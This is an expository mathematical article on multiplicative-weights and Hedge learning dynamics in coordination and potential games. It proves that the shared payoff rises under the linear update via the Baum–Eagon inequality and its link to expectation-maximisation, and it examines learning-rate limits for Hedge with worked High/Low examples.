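# Multiplicative-weights dynamics in coordination games: convergence to equilibrium and the role of regret

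## Coordination games, the multiplicative update and regret

In a coordination game, also called a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff for each combination of actions. No player can gain at another's expense, so the difficulty lies in reaching a good combination when each player controls only its own action. The multiplicative weights update is a rule for learning from repeated play. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The chapter *The Multiplicative Weights Update method* opens by describing how researchers in machine learning, optimisation and game theory discovered the rule independently.

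Suppose all the players in a coordination game apply the multiplicative update simultaneously in every round. Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012), in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, arrived at this system from population genetics, with genes as the players. They call calculating equilibria in such games "trivial", which is true for someone who can see the full payoff table, since its largest entry is an equilibrium. The players have much less information. With twenty players and two actions each, the table has more than a million entries, but each player uses only two numbers per round, one for each of its own actions.

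There is also a general reason to doubt convergence. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A geometric decomposition of finite games*, recall impossibility results by Hart and Mas-Colell showing that no learning rule in which players respond only to their own payoffs reaches a Nash equilibrium (a strategy profile from which no player gains by deviating alone) in every game from every starting point. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins what the other loses, the standard multiplicative rule moves away from the equilibrium. If the same rule converges in coordination games, it must be because the players share a payoff.

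Economists often use "coordination game" more loosely, for any game in which the players want to match, even if they disagree about what to match on. The convergence theorems are about coordination games in the strict sense, where the players have identical payoffs, and the closely related potential games.

### The common value and the value of an action

A game has n players. Player i chooses an action from a finite list, and the combination (a_1, …, a_n) pays u(a_1, …, a_n) to everyone. Players may randomise. A mixed strategy for player i is a probability distribution over its actions, with x_i(a) the probability of action a, and a mixed profile x is a list of mixed strategies, one per player. The players randomise independently, so the probability of a combination is a product. The expected shared payoff, or common value, is therefore

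U(x) = Σ x_1(a_1) · x_2(a_2) ⋯ x_n(a_n) · u(a_1, …, a_n),

where the sum runs over all combinations.

The smallest interesting case has two players who each choose High or Low. Each receives 1 if both choose High, 1/2 if both choose Low, and 0 if they differ. If h_1 and h_2 are the players' probabilities of choosing High, each player's expected payoff is U = h_1h_2 + ½(1 − h_1)(1 − h_2).

The action value q_i(a) is player i's expected payoff from playing a with certainty while the others keep their current mixed strategies. In the High/Low game, q_1(High) = h_2, because High pays 1 exactly when the partner also plays High, and q_1(Low) = (1 − h_2)/2. High is better when the partner plays High more than a third of the time.

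Action values have a second meaning, and most of the theory rests on it. Sort the terms of U by what player i does, and the sum becomes

U(x) = Σ_a x_i(a) · q_i(a).

The value q_i(a) of action a depends only on the other players' probabilities, so differentiating the common value U gives ∂U/∂x_i(a) = q_i(a). Since player i's probabilities must add up to one, player i can raise one only by lowering another. If player i alone moves an amount δ of probability from action b to action a, U changes by δ(q_i(a) − q_i(b)). This holds exactly, for large δ as well as small, because U is linear in each single player's probabilities.

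It stops holding when two players move together. Rearranging the High/Low formula gives

U = 1/3 + (3/2)(h_1 − 1/3)(h_2 − 1/3),

so if the players change their probabilities of High by δ_1 and δ_2 in the same round, U changes by the sum of the two separate effects plus a cross term, (3/2)δ_1δ_2. When the players move in opposite directions the cross term is negative, and neither player can see it coming from its own action values.

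Each player's action values are one part of the gradient of U, and together they make up the whole gradient. *Multiplicative Weights Update as a Distributed Constrained Optimization Algorithm* (Panageas, Piliouras and Wang, 2018) generalises this idea by replacing U with any smooth function of several probability distributions and treating the players as blocks of variables in a maximisation problem. The multiplicative rule has a practical advantage here because multiplying and rescaling always gives valid probabilities, whereas ordinary gradient ascent can step outside the valid set and then needs a projection to bring it back.

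### Two versions of the update

The linear update replaces each probability by

x_i(a) · (1 + ε q_i(a)) / (1 + ε U(x)).

The constant ε > 0 is the learning rate, or step size. The denominator is the sum of all the numerators because U is the average of player i's action values, weighted by its own probabilities. Actions with values above this average gain probability, and those below it lose probability. The rule requires every factor 1 + εq to be positive, which is always true when payoffs are nonnegative.

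When both players choose High with probability 0.40 and ε = 1, the expected payoff is 0.40 for High and 0.30 for Low, so the update multiplies their probabilities by 1.40 and 1.30. The new weights are 0.40 × 1.40 = 0.56 and 0.60 × 1.30 = 0.78, which add up to 1.34, so the new probability of High is 0.56/1.34, or about 0.418.

Hedge, which Freund and Schapire developed, uses an exponential factor:

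x_i(a) · exp(η q_i(a)) / Σ_b x_i(b) · exp(η q_i(b)),

with η as its learning rate. For small steps exp(ηq) is nearly 1 + ηq and the two rules nearly coincide. From 0.40 with a rate of 0.1, the linear update gives 0.4023 and Hedge gives 0.4024. With a rate of 1 the gap is already visible, 0.418 against 0.424. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, remark that the literature makes little distinction between the two, since both have the same guarantee about regret. Their own results depend heavily on the distinction. (They write the exponential factor as 1 − ε raised to the power of an action's cost, which is Hedge with η = −ln(1 − ε).)

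Hedge and the linear update change the odds between two actions a and b differently. Hedge multiplies x_i(a)/x_i(b) by exp(η(q_i(a) − q_i(b))), which depends only on the gap between the two values. The linear update multiplies the same ratio by (1 + εq_i(a))/(1 + εq_i(b)), which also depends on how large the values are. Adding 10 to every payoff in the High/Low game leaves Hedge unchanged but makes the linear update at ε = 1 much slower, since the ratio of factors in the example falls from 1.40/1.30, about 1.077, to 11.40/11.30, about 1.009.

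After t steps of Hedge with a constant η, the probability of an action is proportional to its starting probability times exp(η × the sum of its values so far), so the current strategy depends on the past only through these running totals. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, place Hedge in a larger family with this property, called follow the regularized leader (FTRL). Each member of the family picks the mixed strategy that maximizes its total past payoff minus a penalty. In Hedge the penalty is Σ x(a) log x(a), divided by η, which is smallest when the player spreads its probability evenly. Without a penalty, the player would choose whichever action has the highest total so far, which is a much older rule called fictitious play.

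The players update simultaneously throughout. Each computes its new strategy from the current profile, so it responds to a partner's new strategy only in the following round. A player needs to know only the values of its own actions, including those it hardly ever plays. It does not need to know the payoff table, the others' probabilities, or even how many other players there are. Letting players observe exact expected values is an idealisation, since in real play they would see noisy samples.

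### Nash equilibria and fixed points

A Nash equilibrium is a mixed profile from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, use an equivalent test: every action that a player uses with positive probability must have the highest value of any of that player's actions. The High/Low game has three equilibria. Both players choose High in the first and Low in the second. In the third, each player chooses High with probability 1/3, which makes both actions worth 1/3, less than a player gets at either of the other two. High-High and Low-Low are strict equilibria, meaning pure equilibria at which any player who changes strategy alone loses payoff. A player who switches actions alone loses 1 at High-High and 1/2 at Low-Low.

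An approximate version of Nash equilibrium is useful for measuring progress. A profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by deviating. (This ε is unrelated to the learning rate, though authors use the same letter for both.) When both players choose High with probability 0.30, U is 0.335. A player who deviates alone can get at most 0.35, by always playing Low, so the profile is a 0.015-Nash equilibrium. Each player's probability of High is only 0.033 below its value at the mixed equilibrium and 0.30 above its value at Low-Low.

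A fixed point is a mixed profile that the update leaves unchanged. For both the linear update and Hedge, a profile is a fixed point exactly when, for each player, all the actions played with positive probability have equal value. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, but so do other profiles, because the condition ignores unused actions. In the High/Low game, suppose player 1 plays High for certain and player 2 plays Low for certain. Both receive 0 and either could do better by switching, but the update doesn't change their play, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. The game has five fixed points: the three equilibria and the two mismatches.

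For the same reason, a positive probability stays positive in every later round, though it may shrink towards zero. A run that starts with positive probability on both actions for each player therefore never reaches a mismatch in finite time. Whether it can converge to one in the limit needs a separate proof.

### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

Multiplicative weights became popular because of a guarantee about a single player facing an arbitrary world, and regret is the quantity in that guarantee. After T rounds, a player's regret is the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the total payoff the player actually received. In a coordination game this is

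max_a Σ_t q_i^t(a) − Σ_t U(x^t),

with t running over the rounds. Suppose a partner in the High/Low game plays Low, Low, Low, High. A player who chose High all four times collected 1, while Low throughout would have collected 3/2, so the regret is 1/2. A player who matched the partner every time collected 5/2 and has a regret of −1. The comparison holds the partner's moves fixed and never asks how the partner would have reacted to a different player.

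In the lecture notes *Learning in games*, Farina (2023) calls this external regret, to distinguish it from stricter kinds in which the player may swap one action for another only on the rounds where it used the first. A rule has no regret if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. Hedge has this property against any sequence of payoffs when its learning rate shrinks suitably over time. The memory formula gives some idea why, since the totals in Hedge's exponent are the ones compared in the first term of the regret.

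No-regret players together reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over action combinations that no player would leave for one fixed action chosen in advance. Suppose a fair public coin decides between High-High and Low-Low. Each player's expected payoff is 3/4. A player who ignores the coin and commits to High matches half the time and gets 1/2, while committing to Low gets 1/4. Neither player gains by committing to one action, so the coin toss is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because no pair of independent mixed strategies produces that distribution.

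In repeated play, the round number is the shared signal. If one of the T rounds is picked at random and each player draws an action from the strategy it used in that round, the resulting joint distribution approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria as T grows, provided every player has no regret. This result concerns averages over time and does not establish whether the last iterate, the strategies in use at a given round, converges.

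### Potential games and congestion games

Identical payoffs are a restrictive assumption, and much of the theory holds without it. A potential game has a single function Φ of the action combination such that, whenever one player changes action and the others do not, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. A coordination game is the simplest case, with Φ = u.

Congestion games are the classic source of further examples. Each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it. Palaiopanos and colleagues study a small one with two players and two roads. The first road costs each user 0.25 times the number of users, and the second costs 0.35 times that number. Drivers who take different roads have costs of 0.25 and 0.35, so their payoffs are not identical. One potential for this game is the sum of the costs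 the players would face on arrival if they arrived one at a time. It is 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 with both players on the first road, 0.35 + 0.70 = 1.05 with both on the second, and 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60 with one on each. A driver who leaves a shared first road for the empty second road lowers their cost from 0.50 to 0.35, and the potential falls by the same 0.15, from 0.75 to 0.60. The two changes are equal in every congestion game because the sum does not depend on the order of arrival, so the player who moves can always be treated as the last to arrive.

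It follows that each player's payoff is the potential plus a term that depends only on what the others do. (If the game is stated in costs, the costs and the potential both take a minus sign.) This term changes the player's payoff but not its preference among actions. Legacci and colleagues call two games strategically equivalent when every player faces the same payoff differences in both, and in this sense a potential game is equivalent to the coordination game in which everyone receives Φ. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, splits any game into component games, one for each set of "active" players whose choices affect payoffs in that component. He proves that the original is a potential game if and only if all the active players in each component have identical payoffs there, and Φ is then the sum of those shared payoffs.

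For the learning rules the extra term acts as follows. Write d for its expected value to player i in the current round, so that the value of action a is φ(a) + d, where φ(a) is the slope of the expected potential. Hedge multiplies every action's weight by the same factor exp(ηd), which the rescaling cancels, so Hedge in a potential game takes exactly the steps it would take in the coordination game with payoff Φ. In the linear update the term does not cancel, since

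1 + ε(φ(a) + d) = (1 + εd) · (1 + ε′φ(a)), with ε′ = ε/(1 + εd).

The common factor cancels, leaving the linear update of the coordination game with a different learning rate, which varies with the other players' strategies. In the two-road example, d lies between 0.25 and 0.35, so players with ε = 1 behave as if their rate varied between 0.80 and 0.74. Palaiopanos and colleagues leave out this change in rate when they equate an action's cost with the derivative of the expected potential. The change affects the size of each player's step but not its direction.

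In a coordination game a rise in U benefits every player, but the corresponding quantity in a potential game, Φ, need not track anyone's payoff. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, is a potential game. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Then Φ is 0 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both defect, so moving from mutual cooperation to the maximum of Φ lowers each player's payoff from 3 to 1.

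### The High/Low game in motion

Return to High and Low, with the linear update at ε = 1 and both players starting from the same probability of High. They then stay identical for ever, and one number describes the state. Two starting points, one on each side of 1/3, give these runs:

| Round | High, starting at 0.40 | U | High, starting at 0.30 | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.3400 | 0.300 | 0.3350 |
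| 1 | 0.418 | 0.3441 | 0.292 | 0.3359 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.3507 | 0.283 | 0.3372 |
| 6 | 0.614 | 0.4513 | 0.222 | 0.3519 |
| 12 | 0.965 | 0.9324 | 0.080 | 0.4296 |

U rises in both runs, slowly at first, when High and Low have nearly the same expected payoff, and then faster. The first run approaches High-High, with a payoff of 1. The second approaches Low-Low, with a payoff of only 1/2, even though U rises in every round. In neither run would a player have done better if only that player had shifted probability in the opposite direction.

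With equal starts, U rises because both players move in the same direction. If both are above 1/3, High is the better action for each, so both raise it and both factors in (h_1 − 1/3)(h_2 − 1/3) grow. If both are below 1/3, both lower High, and the product of the two negative factors grows. The rise is less obvious with unequal starts. Suppose player 1 starts at 0.50 and player 2 at 0.30, where U is 0.325. Player 1 lowers High to 0.491 because player 2 mostly plays Low, while player 2 raises High to 0.340 because player 1 plays it half the time. Since they move in opposite directions, the cross term lowers U, but U still rises to 0.335. Both players are now above 1/3 and will climb to High-High.

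With a larger learning rate, the players might have changed places, with player 1 moving to Low just as player 2 moved to High. Does U rise at every round for any learning rate, and under Hedge as well as the linear update? U cannot exceed the largest payoff in the table, so if it keeps rising it must level off, but do the probabilities also settle, or can they wander among profiles of equal value? If they settle, is the limit always a Nash equilibrium, could it be the mixed one, and what determines whether the players reach an equilibrium worth 1 or one worth 1/2? Finally, how long does all this take? Twelve rounds were nearly enough in this game, which has four entries in its table, but Anagnostides and colleagues describe the speed of FTRL rules in potential games as still "wide open" when they took up the question in 2026.

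## Why the linear update always raises the shared payoff

When every player in a coordination game applies the linear update at once, the common value U rises in every round unless the profile is a fixed point. The argument is simplest when the learning rate ε is small. Each player shifts a little probability from actions worth less than U to actions worth more. Taken separately, these shifts raise U by a total of about ε times the sum of the variances of the players' action values. The cross terms are of order ε², so they cannot cancel these gains when ε is small enough.

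This argument does not help at an ordinary learning rate. In the High/Low run that starts from 0.50 and 0.30 with ε = 1, player 1's move alone would have raised U by 0.0005 and player 2's by 0.0099. The cross term lowered U by 0.0006, which is more than player 1's move would have added. A game with n players has cross terms for every pair, every trio and so on.

Players who switch to their best replies simultaneously may never coordinate. Edhan, Hellman and Nehama (2020), in *Making the Most of Potential*, describe a couple who each get 2 if they meet at the symphony hall, 1 if they meet at the beach and 0 if they miss each other. If one starts at the hall and the other at the beach, and both keep switching to their best replies at the same time, they swap places forever. Suppose instead that they use the linear update with ε = 1, starting with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 of going to the hall.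 After one round the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.22, and the expected payoff has risen from 0.27 to 0.49. The update moves both players towards each other's position, as best replies do, but they stop well short of swapping places.

### The proof for two players

We give each pair of actions (a, b) a weight W(a, b) = 1 + εu(a, b) and assume that every weight is positive. The average weight under the current profile is w(x) = 1 + εU(x). Since ε is fixed, U rises exactly when w does.

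Now build a joint distribution over pairs of actions by scaling each pair's current probability by its weight:

y(a, b) = x_1(a) · x_2(b) · W(a, b) / w(x).

Dividing by w(x) makes the total equal to one. Pairs that pay more than average gain probability and the others lose it. To find how often player 1 plays a under y, sum over b:

Σ_b y(a, b) = x_1(a) · (1 + εq_1(a)) / (1 + εU(x)).

This is the linear update. Each player's new strategy x′_i is therefore the marginal of y, the distribution of that player's own action when the other's is ignored. Neither player ever computes y, or could. For the High/Low round above, the numbers are these:

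| Player 1, player 2 | Probability now | Weight W | Under y | Probability next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, High | 0.1500 | 2 | 0.2264 | 0.1666 |
| High, Low | 0.3500 | 1 | 0.2642 | 0.3240 |
| Low, High | 0.1500 | 1 | 0.1132 | 0.1730 |
| Low, Low | 0.3500 | 1.5 | 0.3962 | 0.3364 |

Under y, player 1 chooses High with probability 0.2264 + 0.2642 = 0.4906 and player 2 with probability 0.3396, the same values that the update gave. Playing y would raise the players' payoff from 0.325 to 0.425, but they can't play it because they randomise independently and y correlates their actions. When they play the marginals of y independently, they earn 0.335. Most of the gain is lost, and the proof has to show that some of it always remains.

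Compare the average weights before and after the update. The new one is the sum of x′_1(a) · x′_2(b) · W(a, b). Dividing by w(x) and substituting the definition of y gives

w(x′) / w(x) = Σ y(a, b) · [x′_1(a) / x_1(a)] · [x′_2(b) / x_2(b)].

So the ratio is an average, taken under y, of the product of two growth ratios. (The sum leaves out actions with zero probability, which stay at zero.) Jensen's inequality for the logarithm states that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. Hence

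log w(x′) − log w(x) ≥ Σ y(a, b) · [log(x′_1(a) / x_1(a)) + log(x′_2(b) / x_2(b))].

The first logarithm depends only on a, so it is enough to know how often a occurs under y, and that frequency is x′_1(a). The first part of the sum becomes Σ_a x′_1(a) log(x′_1(a) / x_1(a)). This is the KL divergence of x′_1 from x_1, written KL(x′_1 ‖ x_1), a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The second part is KL(x′_2 ‖ x_2) in the same way, and so

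log w(x′) − log w(x) ≥ KL(x′_1 ‖ x_1) + KL(x′_2 ‖ x_2) ≥ 0.

In the High/Low round, the left side is log(1.3348/1.325) = 0.0074. The divergences are 0.0002 for player 1, who hardly moved, and 0.0037 for player 2, for a total of 0.0038. The other 0.0036 is the slack in Jensen's inequality. It equals the KL divergence of y from the distribution that the players would get by repeating the construction in the next round, so adding this term to the divergences turns the inequality into an equation.

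### Any number of players

Nothing in the argument depends on there being two players. With n of them, the weight belongs to a full combination of actions, y is a distribution over combinations, and the product has n growth ratios whose logarithms separate in the same way. For every coordination game and every ε that keeps all the weights positive,

log(1 + εU(x′)) − log(1 + εU(x)) ≥ Σ_i KL(x′_i ‖ x_i).

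U strictly rises unless x is a fixed point. If U stays the same, every divergence on the right-hand side must be zero, so no player has moved.

The inequality also limits how much the players can move over the whole run. When we add it up over all rounds, the left side telescopes, and the average weight can never exceed the largest weight in the table. The KL divergences, summed over all players and rounds, therefore cannot exceed the log of the ratio of the largest weight to the starting average weight. From 0.50 and 0.30 in High/Low, that is log(2/1.325), about 0.41. By Pinsker's inequality, a player who shifts a total probability of δ between its actions in one round contributes at least 2δ² to the sum, so at most about 2,060 rounds can contain a shift of 0.01 or more. This bound is very loose, as the players in this game need only a dozen or two rounds. It also does not show whether the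 strategies settle, because steps that shrink like 1/t have a finite sum of squares but an infinite sum.

The condition on the weights limits ε only when some payoffs are negative. If the worst payoff is −4, ε must stay below 1/4. Suppose two players each lose 1 when they choose the same action and lose nothing otherwise, so ε must stay below 1. Both start at probability 0.6 on the first action. At ε = 0.9 both move to 0.519 and U rises from −0.520 to −0.501. At ε = 1.5 the weight on matching actions is −0.5, so the reweighted y is no longer a probability distribution and the proof fails. The conclusion fails too, as both players overshoot to 0.273 and U drops to −0.603.

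### The Baum–Eagon inequality

The result is much older than its use in game theory. Baum and Eagon (1967), in *An Inequality with Applications to Statistical Estimation for Probabilistic Functions*, proved it in a form that mentions no games. Take variables x_ij, arranged in groups i, which are non-negative and sum to one within each group. Let P be a polynomial in these variables with non-negative coefficients, homogeneous of degree d, which means that every term multiplies together exactly d variables, counting repeats. Define a map T that sends x to the point with coordinates

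T(x)_ij = x_ij · ∂P/∂x_ij / Σ_k x_ik · ∂P/∂x_ik,

with all the derivatives taken at x. Then P(T(x)) > P(x) unless T(x) = x.

In a coordination game, the groups are the players, the variables are their probabilities, and P is the shared payoff U, which is homogeneous of degree n and has the payoffs as its coefficients. The derivative of U with respect to x_i(a) is q_i(a), so if payoffs are non-negative, the map replaces x_i(a) with x_i(a) · q_i(a)/U(x). This is the limit of the linear update as ε goes to infinity, and Edhan and colleagues call it the parameter-free version.

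Baum and Eagon's proof uses Hölder's inequality and then the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. Jensen's inequality replaces both steps and also gives a lower bound on the increase. The two-player argument extends to any P if, instead of a pair of actions, we pick one term of the polynomial at random with probability proportional to its current value. The new value of x_ij is then proportional to the expected number of times x_ij appears in the chosen term, and the rest follows as before.

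The theorem gives a finite rate if we add a suitable constant to the polynomial. Each player's probabilities sum to one, so adding Σ_a x_i(a) shifts the polynomial's value by a constant and does not affect which profiles are higher, but it adds 1 to every derivative in player i's group. Edhan and colleagues use the polynomial Ψ = Σ_i Σ_a x_i(a) + ηU, whose derivatives are 1 + ηq_i(a), so the Baum–Eagon map of Ψ is the linear update with rate η. Ψ is not homogeneous, because it mixes terms of degree 1 with terms of degree n, but Baum and Sell's *Growth Transformations for Functions on Manifolds* (1968) had already removed the homogeneity requirement. Their argument, which they owed to Oscar Rothaus, pads the shorter terms with dummy variables whose sum is always one. The Jensen proof doesn't need this padding because it works for terms of different degrees.

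### A different rate for each player

The short proof assumes all players share one ε, because it gives each combination a single weight. If player 1 learns at rate 1 and player 2 at rate 4, no single joint distribution of the form used above has both updated strategies as its marginals, so the proof fails at its first step.

Palaiopanos and colleagues got round this with a better polynomial. Write S_i for the sum of player i's probabilities, and m for the size of the most negative payoff in the table (zero if there is none). In terms of payoffs, their construction is

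Q(x) = Σ_i (1/ε_i − m) · S_i + m · S_1 · S_2 ⋯ S_n + U(x).

Every S_i equals one, so Q equals U plus a constant and rises exactly when U does. The derivative of Q with respect to x_i(a) is (1/ε_i − m) + m + q_i(a), which is 1/ε_i + q_i(a). The Baum–Eagon map multiplies x_i(a) by this number and rescales, which is the linear update at player i's own rate ε_i. The Baum–Eagon inequality requires the coefficients of Q to be nonnegative. The product m · S_1 ⋯ S_n adds m to the coefficient of every combination, which raises the lowest payoff to zero. The coefficients 1/ε_i − m are positive exactly when player i's rate keeps all of that player's update factors positive. The update already requires this, so the rates need no further condition.

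The Jensen argument applied to Q turns this into a quantity. Pick a term of Q with probability proportional to its current value. The chance that the term contains player i's action a is x_i(a) · (1/ε_i + q_i(a)) / Q(x), and following the same steps as before gives

U(x′) − U(x) ≥ Σ_i (1/ε_i + U(x)) · KL(x′_i ‖ x_i).

Suppose the players in High/Low start by playing High with probabilities 0.50 and 0.30, and their learning rates are 1 and 4. After one update, player 1's probability is 0.491, as before, and player 2's is 0.391. The shared payoff U rises from 0.325 to 0.347. This is an increase of 0.022, and the inequality guarantees at least 0.011.

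There is also a geometric way to see why the rates don't matter. With non-negative payoffs, the linear update can be written as

x′_i = (1 − t_i) · x_i + t_i · T(x)_i, with t_i = ε_iU / (1 + ε_iU),

where T(x)_i is the parameter-free strategy, with probabilities x_i(a)q_i(a)/U. Each player moves along a straight line towards a fixed target, and a higher rate only carries it further along. In High/Low both targets are 0.46. At rate 1 a player covers about a quarter of the distance and at rate 4 a little over half. No rate takes a player past the target, which is why large rates do no harm. Baum and Sell proved in 1968 that P is at least P(x) at every point of the box formed when each group of variables takes its own partial step towards T(x). Varying the rates across players, and from round to round, just picks different points in the box.

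Baum and Sell contrast this with moving along the gradient, which also uses only first derivatives but is safe only for small steps, and the first derivatives alone don't determine how small. Their box theorem does not guarantee that U rises steadily on the way to the target. In an example they credit to G. R. Blakley, P = x_1² + 4x_2x_3, where the three variables sum to one. Moving from (4/16, 1/16, 11/16) to the target raises P from 0.234 to 0.609, but P is very slightly higher just before the target. So although a bigger step toward the target is always safe, it is not always better.

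### Congestion games, and players who move at different times

Palaiopanos and colleagues state their theorem for congestion games, with costs in place of payoffs. If every player uses the linear update and each 1/ε_i exceeds the largest cost any player can face, the expected potential falls in every round unless the profile is a fixed point.

Their proof needs a repair. For Q to have non-negative coefficients, its constant has to be at least as large as the potential of every combination, but they check only that it is at least as large as every player's cost. In the two-road game the largest cost is 0.70, but the potential with both drivers on the second road is 1.05. If the constant is 0.70, the coefficient of that combination is 0.70 − 1.05 = −0.35. In a coordination game the payoff and the potential are the same, so the problem doesn't arise.

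The fix uses the previous section's result that the linear update in a potential game is the linear update of the coordination game with payoff Φ, at a changed rate. The ascent theorem applies to each round separately and allows every player any admissible rate, so the expected potential still falls if the changed rates are admissible. In the two-road game, this argument works for every ε up to 1.25, while the theorem's condition allows ε up to 1.43. Between the two values the theorem may still be true, but this argument does not prove it. For congestion games in general, the argument works if 1/ε_i is at least the largest value of the potential.

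That ceiling on the learning rate can be low. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2017) pointed out that even the original condition ties the rate to the cost of a road that every player uses at once. With many players, that cost can be huge, and every admissible rate is then very small. Coordination games with non-negative payoffs have no ceiling, however many players there are. Adding a large constant to every payoff can make them non-negative, but it slows the update, as the first section showed.

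Unlike the short proof, the theorem allows separate rates and rounds in which only some players update. Palaiopanos and colleagues show that the expected potential still falls in such rounds if the other players keep their strategies fixed. Averaging the payoff table over the fixed players' strategies leaves a smaller coordination game among those who update, and the same theorem applies to that game. Even an adversary who chooses which players update cannot raise the potential, as long as players who have something to gain eventually get a turn. This is stronger than the usual guarantee for players who switch to better replies, which requires them to move one at a time because simultaneous switches can fail, as the couple above show.

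Giving each player its own learning rate also extends the theorem to weighted potential games. In these games, when player i changes its action, its payoff changes by a fixed multiple of the change in the potential, and this multiple, the player's weight, differs between players. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a constant has the same effect as multiplying its learning rate by that constant, so each player's weight can be included in ε_i.

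### The link with expectation-maximisation

Baum and Eagon were working on hidden Markov models, in which a system jumps between states according to unknown transition probabilities and an observer sees only a signal that depends on the states. The probability of a given record of signals is a sum over all the paths that could have produced it. Each path contributes a product of transition probabilities, so the sum is a polynomial with non-negative coefficients. The Baum–Eagon map for this polynomial uses the current estimates to compute how often, on average, the system made each transition given the record, then takes those expected frequencies as the new estimates. The theorem shows that this never makes the record less likely. The procedure became the Baum–Welch algorithm, the standard case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with unobserved parts.

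The linear update is an EM algorithm. Suppose a lamp lights with probability proportional to the weight W of the combination the players choose. In High/Low with ε = 1, it always lights after High-High, three times in four after Low-Low and half the time after a mismatch. A statistician sees the lamp light but not the actions, and wants the independent strategies that make this most likely. In the first step of EM, the statistician works out y, the probability of each combination given that the lamp lit. In the second, the statistician finds the independent strategies that best fit y, which are its marginals. Each EM iteration is therefore one round of the linear update, and it raises the probability that the lamp lights, which is proportional to 1 + εU. If the players start by choosing High with probabilities 0.50 and 0.30, one round raises that probability from 0.6625 to 0.6674.

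The second step shows what is special about x′. For any profile z at all, Jensen's inequality gives

log w(z) ≥ log w(x) + Σ_i Σ_a x′_i(a) · log(z_i(a) / x_i(a)).

The right side is a lower bound on log w that equals it at z = x and is largest at z = x′. The players therefore maximise a shared lower bound without coordinating. Repeatedly maximising such bounds is called minorization-maximization. Each step reaches a higher point, but the process may not reach the global maximum, which fits the two High/Low runs that ended at payoffs of 1 and 1/2.

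The name also appears in Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, but in a different setting. Their players choose numbers from an interval, pay individual costs on top of a collective benefit, and get aggregate information through a coordinating agent. They add a term that makes the potential strictly concave, so that it has a single peak, and their method then converges exponentially fast to the equilibrium with the highest potential. The common value U in High/Low has a peak at each end, and the linear update adds no term to remove either.

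Hedge does not fit this scheme. With weights W = exp(ηu), taking the marginals of y would multiply x_i(a) by the average of exp(ηu) over the other players' actions. Hedge instead multiplies it by the exponential of the average payoff, which is smaller whenever the payoff is uncertain, by Jensen's inequality. Suppose a partner in High/Low plays each action half the time. For High, the average of the exponentials is 1.86 and Hedge's factor is 1.65 when η = 1. At η = 10 they are about 11,000 and 148. The two nearly agree for small η, but at large η Hedge is no longer taking an EM step, and players who use it can cycle.

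## When Hedge takes steps that are too large

Players who use the linear update raise the common value U at any admissible learning rate. Hedge guarantees this only when the learning rate η is small relative to the spread of the payoffs. With a larger η, the players can lower U in successive rounds, even though they all receive the same payoffs.

### What one player gains by moving alone

Suppose player i updates and nobody else does. Taking logarithms in Hedge's formula gives

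log(x′_i(a) / x_i(a)) = ηq_i(a) − log Z,

where Z is the rescaling factor, which is the same for every action. The player's expected payoff changes by the sum of (x′_i(a) − x_i(a)) · q_i(a) over its actions. If we substitute for q_i(a) from the line above, log Z drops out, because the old and the new probabilities both sum to one. What remains is

Σ_a (x′_i(a) − x_i(a)) · q_i(a) = (1/η) · [KL(x′_i ‖ x_i) + KL(x_i ‖ x′_i)].

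The bracket is the symmetrised KL divergence between the old and new strategies. By Pinsker's inequality, a player who shifts a total probability of δ between actions gains at least 4δ²/η. This is the squared L1 distance between the strategies (the sum of the absolute changes in probability, here 2δ) divided by η. Anagnostides and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for the whole FTRL family, with a different measure of distance for each penalty.

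A player who moves alone therefore never loses by it, but the guaranteed gain from a given shift shrinks as η grows. Shifting a quarter of the probability gains at least 0.25 at η = 1, but the guarantee is only 0.025 at η = 10, and a gain that small is easily cancelled.

### Two players moving at once

When two players update together, U changes by the sum of their separate gains plus a cross term. Suppose player 1 moves probability δ_1 from a mixture of actions r to a mixture p, and player 2 moves δ_2 from a mixture t to a mixture s. The cross term is

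δ_1δ_2 · [u(p, s) − u(p, t) − u(r, s) + u(r, t)].

Two payoffs enter with a plus sign and two with a minus sign. If all the payoffs in the table lie within a range of length S, the bracket cannot be lower than −2S. Combining this with the two gains gives

U(x′) − U(x) ≥ (4/η)(δ_1² + δ_2²) − 2Sδ_1δ_2 ≥ (4/η − S)(δ_1² + δ_2²),

where the last step uses 2δ_1δ_2 ≤ δ_1² + δ_2². Whenever η is below 4/S, U rises unless neither player moves.

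When each player has two actions, the bracket is ±D, where D = u(1,1) − u(1,2) − u(2,1) + u(2,2), and the same steps give the sharper condition η < 8/|D|. In High/Low, S is 1 and D is 1.5, so the general condition allows rates up to 4 and the sharper one up to 5.3.

The players can learn at different rates, η_1 and η_2. U still rises as long as √(η_1η_2) stays below 4/S, so one player can learn fast if the other learns slowly enough. The rate can also start above 4/S. If both players use a rate that shrinks towards zero, as no-regret guarantees require, it falls below 4/S after finitely many rounds, and U rises from then on.

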